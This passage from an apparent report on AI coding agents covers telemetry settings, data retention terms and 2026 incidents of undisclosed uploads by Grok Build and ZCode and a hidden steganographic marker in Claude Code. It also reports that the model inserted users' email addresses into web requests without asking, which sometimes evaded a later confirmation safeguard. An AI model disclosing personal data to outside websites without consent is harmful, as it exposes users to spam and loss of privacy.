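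With only five runs, the paper's 95% interval for five out of five extends down to a true rate of 57%, although a fixed script varies less than a model would. The results also apply only to these versions in headless mode. Li and colleagues have told the vendors about their findings, and Anthropic has released newer versions of Claude Code, so its stop command may have changed since.

In the version tested, Anthropic would have received an incorrect tool result indicating that the task had stopped. Collecting the harness's list of background tasks would not have revealed the mistake, because TaskStop had also removed the task from that list. The mistake might be discovered when the agent tries to start the server again and gets a message that its network port is already in use.

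## Usage metrics and error reports

Besides its requests to the model, a harness can send telemetry to the provider. Telemetry consists of usage metrics, such as how often the agent edits files, and error reports from when the program fails. Unlike model requests, telemetry isn't needed for the agent to work, so providers let users turn it off.

To fix the token refresh test in Codex CLI, the agent would probably search, read files and run the tests with the `shell` tool, and edit with `apply_patch`. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex counts tool calls by tool name and records how long each took and whether it succeeded. The metrics for this job would include four `shell` calls and one `apply_patch` call, along with the length of the turn and the number of tokens. They would not include the search term, the test output or the text of `auth.ts`, all of which OpenAI receives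 in the model requests.

### Telemetry for the provider and records for the customer

Claude Code and Codex can also send records of their activity to a server that the customer runs or chooses, using a common standard called OpenTelemetry. This export is off until the customer turns it on, and it does not send the records to the provider.

The two kinds of telemetry are easy to confuse because their settings have similar names. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1` turns on the export to the customer's collector. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` stops the metrics that go to Anthropic. A company that wants its own records but doesn't want to send metrics to Anthropic would set both.

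Codex also separates the customer's export, controlled by its `[otel]` settings, from OpenAI's metrics, controlled by its `[analytics]` setting, so turning off one doesn't affect the other. The customer's records include the length of each prompt, but Codex adds the text only if the customer sets `log_user_prompt = true`. The record of a tool result contains a snippet of the output, so a collector could still receive a few lines from a file that the agent printed, even with prompt logging off.

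### The three products compared

The table shows what each harness sends to its provider when the user connects directly to that provider's own service.

| Data | Contents | Recipient | Default | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code metrics | Latency, reliability, usage patterns | Anthropic | On | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
| Claude Code error reports | Error messages, and where in its own code the program failed | Sentry, an outside company, as of mid-2026 | On for individual subscribers only | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING=1` |
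| Claude Code `/feedback` | The conversation, including code | Anthropic | Available, but sends nothing until the user submits a report | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND=1` |
| Claude Code session survey | A rating, plus the transcript if the user agrees | Anthropic | On | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY=1` |
| Claude Code hostname check | The name of a website the agent is about to open | Anthropic | On | `skipWebFetchPreflight: true` |
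| Codex metrics | Counts and timings of requests, tool calls and features | OpenAI | On | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` |
| Codex `/feedback` | A report that the user submits | OpenAI | Available, as in Claude Code | `enabled = false` under `[feedback]` |
| Gemini CLI usage statistics | Telemetry, and under some sign-ins also prompts, answers and code | Google | On | The Usage Statistics setting |

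Claude Code also has a broader switch, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, which turns off its metrics, error reports, feedback and surveys. The hostname check continues unless the user turns it off separately.

### Metrics and errors in Claude Code

In August 2025, Anthropic documented that Claude Code sent its metrics to Statsig, an outside analytics service. By mid-2026, Claude Code sent them to Anthropic. In both versions of the documentation, Anthropic promises that this logging "does not include any code or file paths".

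Anthropic did not extend that promise to error reports. It is harder to keep private information out of these reports because error messages often include whatever the program was handling when it failed. For example, "cannot open /home/anna/clients/rossi/tax.xlsx" contains a user's name, a client's name and a file path.

Anthropic has since restricted what error reports contain and whose machines send them. Soldani's handbook, which reflects the documentation of 12 November 2026, says that Claude Code now removes file paths, email addresses, other personal information and known patterns of secrets before a report leaves the machine. In mid-2026, error reporting was on by default for everyone who connected directly to Anthropic. By November, it applied only to people signed in with a Pro, Max or Ultra subscription, and not if their organisation had an agreement on zero data retention or on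 US health-privacy rules. Developers who use a company's Team plan or an API key therefore no longer send error reports.

### Feedback and surveys in Claude Code

The `/feedback` command sends Anthropic a copy of the conversation, including code. By default it sends only the current session, but the user can include other sessions from the same project over the past 24 hours or 7 days. The user can also have Claude Code open an issue in a public GitHub repository. According to Soldani, Claude can now draft a feedback report itself, but the draft stays on the machine until the user sends it.

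Claude Code sometimes displays the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic records only the rating, and "Dismiss" also counts as a response. A second question may follow about whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user selects "Yes", Claude Code uploads the transcript, the transcripts of any subagents and the raw session log. If the user declines, it uploads nothing.

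Claude Code removes known patterns of API keys and tokens before this upload, but Anthropic states that source code and file contents are sent unchanged. Pattern matching would probably miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, and it would not remove a customer's name from a test file.

Anthropic says it can't use transcripts from the survey to train its models. It makes no such commitment for `/feedback` reports, which it says it may use to improve its products and services.

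### The hostname check

Before Claude Code's WebFetch tool retrieves a web page, it sends the page's hostname to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist of unsafe sites. For `https://wiki.example.com/plans/merger`, Anthropic's server receives only `wiki.example.com`. Claude Code keeps the result for five minutes, so fetching several pages from the same site within that time requires only one check.

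The check adds little to what Anthropic receives when Anthropic also runs the model, because the model's tool call already contains the full address. It matters more when a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, because the check still sends hostnames directly from the company's machines to Anthropic. An internal hostname could reveal a project or a supplier.

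If a company blocks its machines from contacting `api.anthropic.com`, WebFetch stops working because it can't check addresses against the blocklist. The company can turn off the check, but Claude Code will then try any address. Anthropic recommends adding permission rules that limit which sites the tool may open. The check is part of WebFetch, so a shell command that downloads a page would not normally trigger it.

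### Claude through another cloud

Metrics, error reports and feedback uploads to Anthropic are off by default when a user reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's cloud, Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS. The `/feedback` command instead saves an archive on the user's machine, and the archive stays there unless the user forwards it. The session survey and the hostname check remain on.

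Metrics are off by default for Bedrock, Google's cloud and Foundry unless another company's platform runs Claude Code and sets a variable to indicate that it manages the model connection. A developer using Claude Code inside such a platform may not know that it has set this variable.

Anthropic also offers organisations a gateway that their developers can sign in through. Soldani reports that signing in this way stops usage analytics, error reports and survey ratings from going to Anthropic, and that no setting turns them back on.

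### Side effects of turning telemetry off

Turning off telemetry in Claude Code also stops it from fetching feature flags, which are values from Anthropic's servers that switch features on or off. Some features then stop working, including skills and plugins that sync with the user's account.

The effects of turning telemetry off change between versions. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic extended automatic summaries of idle conversations to subscribers with telemetry off. On 6 November, it changed auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's tool calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. If telemetry is off and Anthropic's server can't check a call, Claude Code now asks the user to approve it or blocks it. Previously, Claude Code could fall back on a classifier built into the program, and users can still restore that behaviour with a setting.

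The 6 November release also added a variable that stops feature flags but leaves telemetry on. The variable doesn't help users who want all the features without sending metrics. They still have to weigh a small gain in privacy against losing features they may use every day.

### Codex metrics

OpenAI describes the metrics it collects as a small amount of anonymous data on Codex's usage and health, without personally identifiable information. It publishes a long list of them. Every metric includes the login type, model name and Codex version. Some count how often users approve or deny a tool call, undo the agent's work or run a shell command themselves. One records whether a conversation started in a git repository. Another counts the configurations of other coding agents that Codex detects, which could help OpenAI estimate how many users are coming from a competitor.

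Some metrics include names, which might reveal more than a count does. Codex reports the name of a skill (a reusable set of instructions) when it adds the skill to a conversation, and it normally reports the names of MCP tools. If a user writes a skill called `acme-merger-model` and Codex sends that name unchanged, OpenAI learns something about the user's work even though the metric contains no code. The catalogue lists the field but has no information on whether Codex replaces private names.

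OpenAI mentions no exception for people who use Codex with another company's model or a model running on their own computer, so Codex may still send metrics to OpenAI by default even when their prompts don't go there. Anthropic is more cautious, since Claude Code's metrics are usually off when Claude runs on another company's cloud.

OpenAI names the source file that defines most of the metrics, so readers can check the catalogue against Codex's public code.

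### One setting with several meanings in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI has a single setting, Usage Statistics, for all optional data collection. Under a November 2025 version of Google's *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice*, what the setting covered depended on how the user signed in.

For users with a personal Google account or a free API key, the setting covered anonymous telemetry as well as prompts, answers and code, which Google could use to improve its models. For users with a Standard or Enterprise licence, a paid API key or a key for Vertex AI (part of Google's cloud service), it covered only the telemetry.

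The effect of turning the setting off also depended on the type of API key. With a free key, Google would still use the data "as described in How Google Uses Your Data", a passage elsewhere in its terms. With a paid key, Google logged prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations of its rules, regardless of the setting. In the same document, Google told paid users that their prompts and code "are not collected". Google has to receive a prompt to answer it, and it stores the prompts it logs, so these statements are consistent only if "collected" has a narrower meaning than "received" or "stored".

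Google was also vague about the telemetry. Its example, "commands run", could mean Gemini CLI's own commands or the shell commands that the agent runs. Shell commands would reveal much more. As with Codex, readers can check the code to see which kind is collected.

By August 2026, Google had removed its explanation of the usage statistics setting. Google's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* places usage statistics under the company's general privacy policy, and users can still opt out. The personal sign-in, where the setting applied most broadly, had stopped working for most people in June. But a user who reads only the new page can't tell whether the setting ever applies to prompts and code.

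### Claude Code's source and the promise about metrics

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code's source by mistake. As Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains, a routine update included an internal debugging file. That file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Copies spread on GitHub within hours.

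Anthropic called the incident a packaging issue caused by human error and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an early version of the tool had also exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

The March code gives outsiders some way to check the promise that metrics contain no code or file paths. One copy, *source dump of claude code*, includes a file that defines three privacy levels. At the default level, everything is on. The `no-telemetry` level turns off events sent to Anthropic, events sent to the monitoring company Datadog, and the survey. The `essential-traffic` level also turns off automatic updates, release notes and other background connections. If a user's settings specify different levels, Claude Code applies the strictest.

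This matches what Anthropic tells users about the switches, except that Anthropic's mid-2026 documentation names Sentry as an outside recipient of error reports and doesn't mention Datadog. Anthropic may have stopped using Datadog by then or left it out of the documentation.

The file also shows that a user who chooses the strictest level for privacy stops receiving automatic updates and any security fixes they contain.

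Amplifying studied the same code and counted the outside products it names. The program can recognise 29 kinds of environment it might be running in. The part that logs requests to the model can recognise seven gateways, which are services that pass requests between the harness and the model. If Claude Code sends Anthropic labels identifying these environments and gateways, the company can learn which hosting service or gateway a customer uses without receiving any code or file path.

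Unofficial accounts of the code also describe an event at launch that includes the user's email address and identifiers for the account and organisation. In these accounts, a mechanism removes identifying values before events reach Datadog, while Anthropic keeps those values in a restricted database. The accounts are second-hand, but they are compatible with the promise, which excludes code and file paths and does not mention identity. Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic doesn't call its metrics anonymous in this documentation.

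Anthropic receives the text of every file Claude reads through model requests, so turning off telemetry would not stop it. Some commentators took the code as proof that Anthropic uploads all of these files.

So the published code supports Anthropic's description of the opt-outs. These findings neither contradict nor prove the promise about metrics. To prove it, someone would have to trace every value the program puts into an event, or capture and read the events as they leave a machine. The result would apply only to the version tested, and Anthropic changes Claude Code almost daily.

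### What metrics can tell a provider

Metrics help answer questions about large numbers of users. OpenAI can use its counts to learn how often people deny a shell command, whether a new version made turns slower, or how many Windows machines fail to set up the sandbox. Sandbox failures matter for safety because users then lack the sandbox's protection, and OpenAI could discover these failures without reading any prompts.

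The usage metrics leave out people who turn off telemetry and most companies that reach Claude through another provider's cloud. Claude Code's error reports now come only from individual subscribers, so Anthropic might be slow to notice a fault that appears mainly on company networks.

A provider can learn very little about any single action from metrics. Suppose one agent runs `rm -r build`, which deletes temporary files that the next build will recreate, and another runs `rm -r photos`, which deletes the only copy of a family's pictures. The Codex metrics record each as one successful call to `shell`. If the second user pressed undo, OpenAI would count that too, but it couldn't tell from the count what the user had lost or whether the undo restored it.

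## Data sent without the user's knowledge

A harness can send data that its developer's documentation doesn't mention. Four cases became public in 2026 because users examined the software on their own machines. In three of them, xAI's Grok Build, Z.ai's ZCode and Anthropic's Claude Code each prepared the data for their own provider. In the fourth, Claude Code sent users' email addresses to outside websites.

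### How outsiders check a harness

The most direct way to find out what a harness sends over the network is to record it, which is called traffic capture. Harnesses encrypt their connections, so a simple network monitor shows only where the data goes and how much is sent. To read the contents, a tester can route the traffic through a proxy on the same machine and set the machine to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy then decrypts each request, saves a copy and forwards the request to its destination.

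A tester can also change the harness. Zechner (2025) added JavaScript to Claude Code to log every request and response to a file. He did this because the local transcript left out the system prompt, the tool definitions and the requests to Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

A traffic capture can prove that certain data left the machine during a certain run, but not that the harness never sends a given kind of data, because another version, account or server setting might produce different traffic.

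To find out whether a file is being sent, a tester can put a unique string in it and later search the recorded traffic for that string. If the string turns up, the contents of that file left the machine. If it doesn't, the file may still have left in compressed or encrypted form, or over a connection that the tester didn't record.

Reading the harness's code, whether published or extracted from the installed program, shows what the harness can send and under what conditions, including conditions that never occur on the tester's own machine. It doesn't show which settings the provider's server returns or how often a condition occurs in practice.

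With any of these methods, the tester cannot see what happens to the data once it reaches the company. Scientific American examined this problem in the case of a Claude Code signal that tracks whether users are getting frustrated. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the magazine that how a company uses such information is "a separate governance question".

### Grok Build

Grok Build is xAI's coding agent for the terminal. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer account. The pseudonymous researcher planted files in the test repositories and sent all of Grok's traffic through a proxy that logged the address, size and outcome of each request.

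The captures showed two streams of data. The first consisted of model requests, including the files Grok had read. One of these was a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, and Grok sent the fake secrets planted in it unchanged. They didn't look like real keys, so cereblab doesn't rule out a filter that catches realistic ones.

The second stream went to a storage service. It contained a copy of the repository and an archive of the session, which included the same secrets.

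To measure the second stream, cereblab created a 12 GB repository of random data, which compression can't shrink. Grok read none of the files. Its model requests totaled about 192 KB, but it uploaded 5.10 GiB to storage, mostly in 73 pieces of about 75 MB each. xAI's server accepted every piece. The upload was still running when cereblab ended the capture, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have sent all 12 GB.

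cereblab emphasizes the ratio between the two streams, which is about 27,800 to 1. That number depends on the size of the repository and on how much work the model did, and xAI's server refused four of the five model requests because the account had used up its quota. The refusals do support a different point. The uploads continued after the model had stopped answering, so Grok was not sending the repository in order to get an answer.

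The volume of data made it very likely that Grok was uploading unread files. To recover one, cereblab planted a file with a unique marker in a real project and told Grok to reply "OK" without reading or opening anything. Grok uploaded a 152 KB git bundle, which is a single file containing a repository and its history. From the captured bundle, cereblab rebuilt the project, with 47 files and four commits, and found the unread file with its marker intact. The same test on a second project gave the same result.

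A git bundle contains what developers have committed, so it would include a password that someone committed years ago and later deleted. A file that nobody committed would not be in the bundle. It could still reach xAI if Grok read it, but cereblab didn't test files that git was configured to ignore.

cereblab ran the planted-file test with the account setting "Improve the model" turned off. Grok uploaded the repository anyway, and xAI's server still sent the harness `trace_upload_enabled: true`. The setting controlled whether xAI could train on the data and had no effect on whether Grok uploaded it.

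A user called wetlink, commenting on cereblab's analysis, found that adding `disable_codebase_upload = true` to Grok's configuration file stopped the repository upload, even when other settings forced uploads on. Users had to know about this setting and add it themselves.

In an earlier draft, cereblab concluded that the large uploads failed and never left the machine. It had measured only one Grok process, whose network traffic was under 1 MB. A separate process handled uploads, and some went straight to Google's storage servers, so the measurement missed them. cereblab retracted the claim after capturing the traffic.

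wetlink checked the logs of an identical copy of Grok on another machine and found 339 repository uploads in its queue, including some from a session in which the "repository" was the user's entire home folder. Willison (2026) quotes another user who reported that Grok uploaded SSH keys, a password manager's database, documents and photos from a home folder. The logs show only that Grok queued the uploads, and no published capture supports the second user's account.

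cereblab also tested other coding agents. The Hacker News reports that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini sent none while idle, but a usage quota interrupted its test on a realistic task, so the result for Gemini is weaker. These results fit the earlier description of model requests.

The uploads stopped on 13 July. cereblab ran the same 0.2.93 program six more times and recorded no requests to storage. xAI's server was now returning `disable_codebase_upload: true`, and the developer Peter Dedene received the same value on his account. xAI had stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its server, without updating the program. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, so xAI could use the same setting to turn uploads back on.

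xAI responded on X and did not publish a security advisory. It said that it never stored code from enterprise teams with zero data retention, and that consumers could run `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete earlier data. cereblab tested the command and found that it changed retention but did not block what the harness sent. Elon Musk promised that xAI would delete everything users had uploaded until then. On 14 July, cereblab noted that xAI had not yet confirmed that the deletion was complete.

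By 15 July, xAI had also released Grok Build's source under the Apache 2.0 licence. The company claimed in its announcement, which Willison quotes, that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." That contradicts cereblab's test unless xAI meant some setting other than "Improve the model".

The captures show that Grok sent whole repositories and that xAI's storage service accepted them. They don't show whether xAI trained on the code or whether any employee read it, and cereblab doesn't claim that either happened. When The Hacker News published its report, xAI had not explained why Grok uploaded full repositories by default, how long xAI kept them or how many users the uploads affected.

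### ZCode

ZCode is a desktop coding agent from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) describes how a developer freeing up disk space in September 2026 noticed that ZCode's data folder took up over 700 MB. In the folder he found a 313 MB encrypted archive and a status file. According to the status file, the archive was a full snapshot of one of his commercial projects, and 564 attempts to upload it had failed.

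To find out where the archive was supposed to go, ferstar extracted the program's code. ZCode first requests upload permission from Z.ai's server and receives a public key. It compresses the project, encrypts it with a one-time key, and encrypts that key with the public key. It sends the result directly to Alibaba Cloud, which notifies Z.ai when the archive arrives. Decrypting the archive requires a private key that stays on Z.ai's servers, so ferstar couldn't open the copy of his project on his disk.

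If a tester planted a file containing a marker, a traffic capture would include the archive, but the encryption would prevent the tester from searching it for the marker. However, ZCode had saved a readable list of the 42,411 files in one snapshot. Nearly 90% of the data came from the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history and, here, 196 MB of cached large files. ZCode had excluded `node_modules`, the folder for downloaded libraries.

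ferstar argues that a key only the server can use has one purpose, which is to let Z.ai read the code whenever it wants. The key does show that Z.ai intended its own servers to be able to open the archives, so they were not private backups for the user. But there is a less sinister reason why a server might need to read them. Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) connects the uploads to Repo Wiki, a feature that generates an AI-written guide to a project. Z.ai's documentation describes Repo Wiki as something the user starts by clicking "Generate wiki", so the feature would not justify uploading projects from people who never clicked it.

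Reports conflict on how much Z.ai received. *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) reports that ZCode uploaded the 313 MB snapshot, but ferstar's status file records only failures. The evidence from ferstar therefore proves that ZCode packed the project and kept trying to send it, but not that the snapshot arrived. *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a 15 KB file did get through and that a second blogger, Feng Ruohang, had a similar experience.

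Novaknown cites public reports from 18 September that the server accepted snapshots even though the relevant setting appeared to be off. ferstar also found that the switches in ZCode's interface didn't stop the uploads. The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* reports that other developers said there was no switch at all.

One of the more serious accusations came from a firm called Chengming Technology, which claimed that ZCode had uploaded six of the firm's workspaces, including database passwords and employees' personal information. The firm withdrew the statement within days, explaining that it had "wrong evidence".

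Z.ai apologised on 18 September. It attributed the uploads to a feature called "Codebase Indexing", which was on by default, and said it had fixed the problem and deleted the data. On 21 September, it disabled some features and published ZCode's source code. The Standard's *Z.AI open-sources ZCode after coding tool uploads local data silently* reports that Z.ai also said it had never used the data to train models.

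Users can't confirm the deletion, because they can't inspect Z.ai's storage or open the archives. Z.ai cited an assessment by the security firm NSFOCUS and a think tank affiliated with China's industry ministry, which found that the users' code was gone. That is better evidence than the company's own claim, but Z.ai announced the finding before it released the full report.

The claim that the uploads have stopped is easier to check. Readers can look for the upload code in the published source, but they would also have to confirm that the program people install matches it. As of 21 September, Novaknown knew of no independent retest. Three days later, TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported that Z.ai had completed a security overhaul.

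Stan (2026) reports in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that Z.ai published the source code without the record of changes. Readers therefore can't use the source code to find out when Z.ai added the upload feature or how the feature changed. They would need copies of the older programs.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

The marker in Claude Code carried very little information, but Anthropic had hidden it. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed it first and traced it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) published the relevant code from version 2.1.196 at the end of June. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

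Claude Code tells the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." When the user had set a custom address for model requests, it used this sentence for the marker and checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. It also checked whether the address contained a keyword such as `deepseek` or `zhipu`, the names of Chinese AI companies, and whether the address was on a list of domains that included large Chinese companies and services that forward or resell access to AI models.

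If the time zone matched, the hyphens in the date became slashes. The other two checks determined which of four almost identical apostrophes appeared in "Today's". The eight possible combinations of date format and apostrophe could record a yes or no for each of the three checks. Anthropic had scrambled the lists of domains and keywords, so a plain text search of the program wouldn't find them.

Most traffic captures would have missed the marker. Claude Code skipped the checks if the user had kept Anthropic's standard address, and Thereallo's machine would have sent the normal sentence. Even if a capture contained the marker, the sentence would have looked normal unless the tester compared the character codes. Reading the code showed all the conditions at once, and Anthropic's digital signature on the program ruled out a tampered copy.

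The code doesn't show what Anthropic did with the marker. A request with a custom address goes to that address first, so Anthropic would receive the marker only if whoever runs the server there passed the sentence on to Claude. Thereallo assumes that Anthropic's servers then decoded the marker, which an outsider can't observe.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called the marker "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, in which another company trains a model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic therefore probably used the signal, or at least planned to. He also said the team now had stronger protections and would remove the marker in the next day's release. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) covered the removal on 1 July.

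屠 (2026) points out in the Chinese-language report *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* that Anthropic did not dispute the technical findings or explain why it had kept the check secret.

Thereallo considers the aim reasonable but objects to the concealment, since Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field. A reseller could easily delete a documented field, which may be why Anthropic hid the signal in a sentence. But once someone had read the code, a reseller could also easily defeat the hidden version by changing a hostname or a time zone. A developer in Shanghai whose employer runs its own internal gateway would also have triggered the marker, even with no connection to a reseller.

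Alibaba reacted by banning its employees from using Claude Code for work. Ars Technica (2026) cites a company memo that refers to "back-door risks". The term exaggerates what Thereallo found. The published code adds a signal to a request the user is already sending, but it gives Anthropic no access to the machine.

### Email addresses sent to other websites

The function that inserted the date also inserted a sentence that gave the model the user's email address. This sent Anthropic no new information, because it already had the address from the user's account. But the model could now put the address into the commands it wrote.

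Xataka's *Claude Code guardaba tu correo para saber quién eres* reports that several users caught Claude Code sending their email addresses to EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings. EDGAR, like some other websites, asks automated programs to provide contact details. When the model wrote a command to fetch data, it put the user's address in the user agent, the text that identifies a program to a website, without asking the user.

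The model decided to put the address in the user agent when EDGAR requested a contact. Nobody had programmed Claude Code to do this, and the harness doesn't do it by default. Someone reading the source could have seen that the model received the address, but couldn't have predicted what the model would do with it. Thereallo had published the relevant line in June, in an article about the date marker.

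The disclosures leave traces on the user's machine. If the model wrote the address directly into a command, the local transcript should contain it, so users can search their transcripts for their address. Anthropic could also have detected the disclosures in its own model traffic if it stored the commands and had a reason to search them.

РБК-Україна's *Claude Code зливає особисті дані користувачів* describes a complaint that a user called taylor-edwards posted on GitHub on 5 November. The user reported receiving dozens of spam emails a day after using Claude Code. Others described similar disclosures, but the public evidence was thinner than in the Grok Build case, with no raw request headers or steps for reproducing the problem.

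The spam could also have had another cause. A better test would be to register for Claude Code with an address used nowhere else. If strangers wrote to that address, it must have leaked, but the user still wouldn't know whether a command, a website or the account provider was responsible.

Lydia Hallie of the Claude Code team apologised on Hacker News. She said the team had given the model users' email addresses because users had complained about it making something up, and had not expected it to use the addresses to identify them to websites. *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs* (Claessens, 2026) reports that Anthropic had received warnings about the problem for several months. Xataka dates the discussion to at least July.

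From version 2.1.317, Claude Code asks by default before it sends the user's address. This safeguard doesn't reliably cover scripts that Claude writes and then runs. The user taylor-edwards was already using version 2.1.318, and some users who tested the safeguard found that the address was still sent.

Anthropic has said it will remove the address from what the model receives. That should prevent most of these disclosures, because the model would no longer have the address when a website asks for one. The model could still come across it while working, for example in the author field of a git commit, and give it to a website.

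## How long the data is kept and who may read it

In the Grok Build case, opting out of training and retention did not stop the upload. Other providers' terms also treat receiving data, storing it and training on it as separate steps. A provider receives a prompt when the harness sends it, and stores the prompt if it keeps a copy after the model answers. It may also use software to scan the prompt for misuse, have an employee read it, and train a future model on it.

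A provider has to receive the requests its coding agent sends, but it doesn't have to store them, let employees read them, or train on them. Its server can scan a request in memory and then discard it, leaving nothing to read or train on later. A provider can also store millions of sessions for 30 days without any employee opening them.

### Standard terms

The table covers prompts and outputs, including the file contents and command output that the harness puts into requests. A dash marks terms not confirmed from the company's own pages.

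| Account | How long the provider keeps the text | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Free, Pro, Max or Ultra, model improvement on | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Anthropic Free, Pro, Max or Ultra, model improvement off | 30 days | No |
| Anthropic Team, Enterprise or API | 30 days | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic with zero data retention | Not after the response, with exceptions | Only if the customer opts in |
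| OpenAI, ChatGPT plans and standard API | — | — |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Not after the response, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | — |
| Google, personal account or free API key | — | Allowed under the November 2025 terms |
| Google, Standard or Enterprise licence | — | — |
| Google, paid API key | "Limited" time, with no figure in the November 2025 terms | — |

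Claude Code's documentation lists a five-year retention period for consumers who allow their data to be used for model improvement. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes the period more narrowly, saying the company may keep the data in its training pipelines for up to five years in a de-identified format. Code is hard to de-identify because a source file may contain the name of its author, a client or an internal server.

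The five-year retention period applies only to sessions that the user starts or resumes after turning model improvement on. If the user turns it off again, Anthropic stops using old and new sessions for future training. It can't take them out of models it has already trained, and it leaves them in training runs already in progress.

The table also simplifies the business terms. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company will delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but that products in which people save and continue conversations keep their coding sessions. Claude Code's documentation lists 30 days for Team and Enterprise without that exception. For a local session, which the user resumes from a file on disk, the 30-day limit probably applies unless the customer has turned on the compliance record described below.

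Google's page for Gemini CLI users gives no retention periods and refers them to different terms depending on how they sign in. *Zero Data Retention AI* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports that Google's Gemini Developer API stores a request unless the caller sets `store=false`, and that zero retention on Google's cloud service requires a contract amendment. The guide is a second-hand source and doesn't specify how long Google stores the requests.

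### Feedback and flagged sessions

Anthropic keeps some Claude Code sessions for longer than the account's standard retention period. It keeps transcripts that users share after the session survey for up to six months. It keeps `/feedback` reports, which may include a copy of the conversation, for five years, even if the account's standard period is 30 days.

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore know for five years after deleting the text that it had flagged a session, but be unable to reread the session to check whether the flag was right.

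### Who may read stored sessions

By default, Anthropic's employees can't open a consumer's conversation unless the consumer agrees to share it as feedback. Designated members of the Trust & Safety team can also read conversations when they need to enforce the usage policy.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes who can read the text retained from business customers using models that require retention. A small set of approved reviewers can read it through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Customers mostly have to trust this description, although eligible organisations can get audit logs of access to their data.

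### What zero data retention covers

With zero data retention, Anthropic still receives and scans every prompt. It promises not to store the text, except to meet legal duties or address misuse, so it can keep a flagged session for up to two years.

Anthropic offers zero data retention separately for Claude Enterprise and for API keys. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the Enterprise version isn't part of the standard plan, and Anthropic has to approve the customer and enable it for each organisation. It covers requests Claude Code sends to the model on Anthropic's own platform. A company that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has to consult Amazon's terms instead.

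According to Soldani, even an approved organisation's agreement does not cover chats on claude.ai, account records, usage statistics linked to email addresses, or anything that an MCP server or another company's tool processes. If the agent sends a customer record to an outside ticket system, that system's operator decides how long to keep it.

Anthropic's servers also turn off Claude Code features that need stored conversations:

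- cloud sessions
- Remote Control
- `/feedback` and its variants
- artifacts, which are web pages that Claude Code publishes from a session
- Claude Tag, a shared assistant that remembers a team's channels

Remote Control sessions count as local, but while Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the transcript on its servers to keep the user's devices in sync.

The API version gives customers less protection against mistakes. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists features that the agreement doesn't cover, such as batch processing, which stores data for 29 days, and code execution on Anthropic's servers, which can store it for up to 30 days. The server usually accepts requests that use these features, and each feature's own retention period then applies. Prompt caching is allowed because Anthropic holds the cache in memory and deletes it soon after it expires.

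Both versions apply to an organisation's account, not to its laptops or code. Suppose a bank has zero data retention, but one of its developers signs in to Claude Code on her work laptop with her personal Pro account. Consumer terms then apply to her requests, even when they contain the bank's code. If she has the model improvement setting on, Anthropic may keep that code for up to five years and train on it. Her requests would also fall outside the bank's agreement if she used another organisation's API key.

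The bank can require its developers to log in to its own organisation through managed settings, which they can't override. Soldani warns that this only partly closes the gap. The check covers claude.ai logins, but it doesn't verify which organisation owns a credential from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for API customers.

### Models that require retention

Anthropic requires data retention by default for some of its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designated on 9 June 2026, and their 5.1 and 5.2 successors. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer. The rule also applies when the models are used through other companies' clouds, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the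 cloud provider keeps the retained data.

The rule mainly affects business customers with zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored consumers' sessions. If an organisation hasn't met the retention requirement, the server rejects its requests to Fable 5. API customers can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace and keep zero retention in the others.

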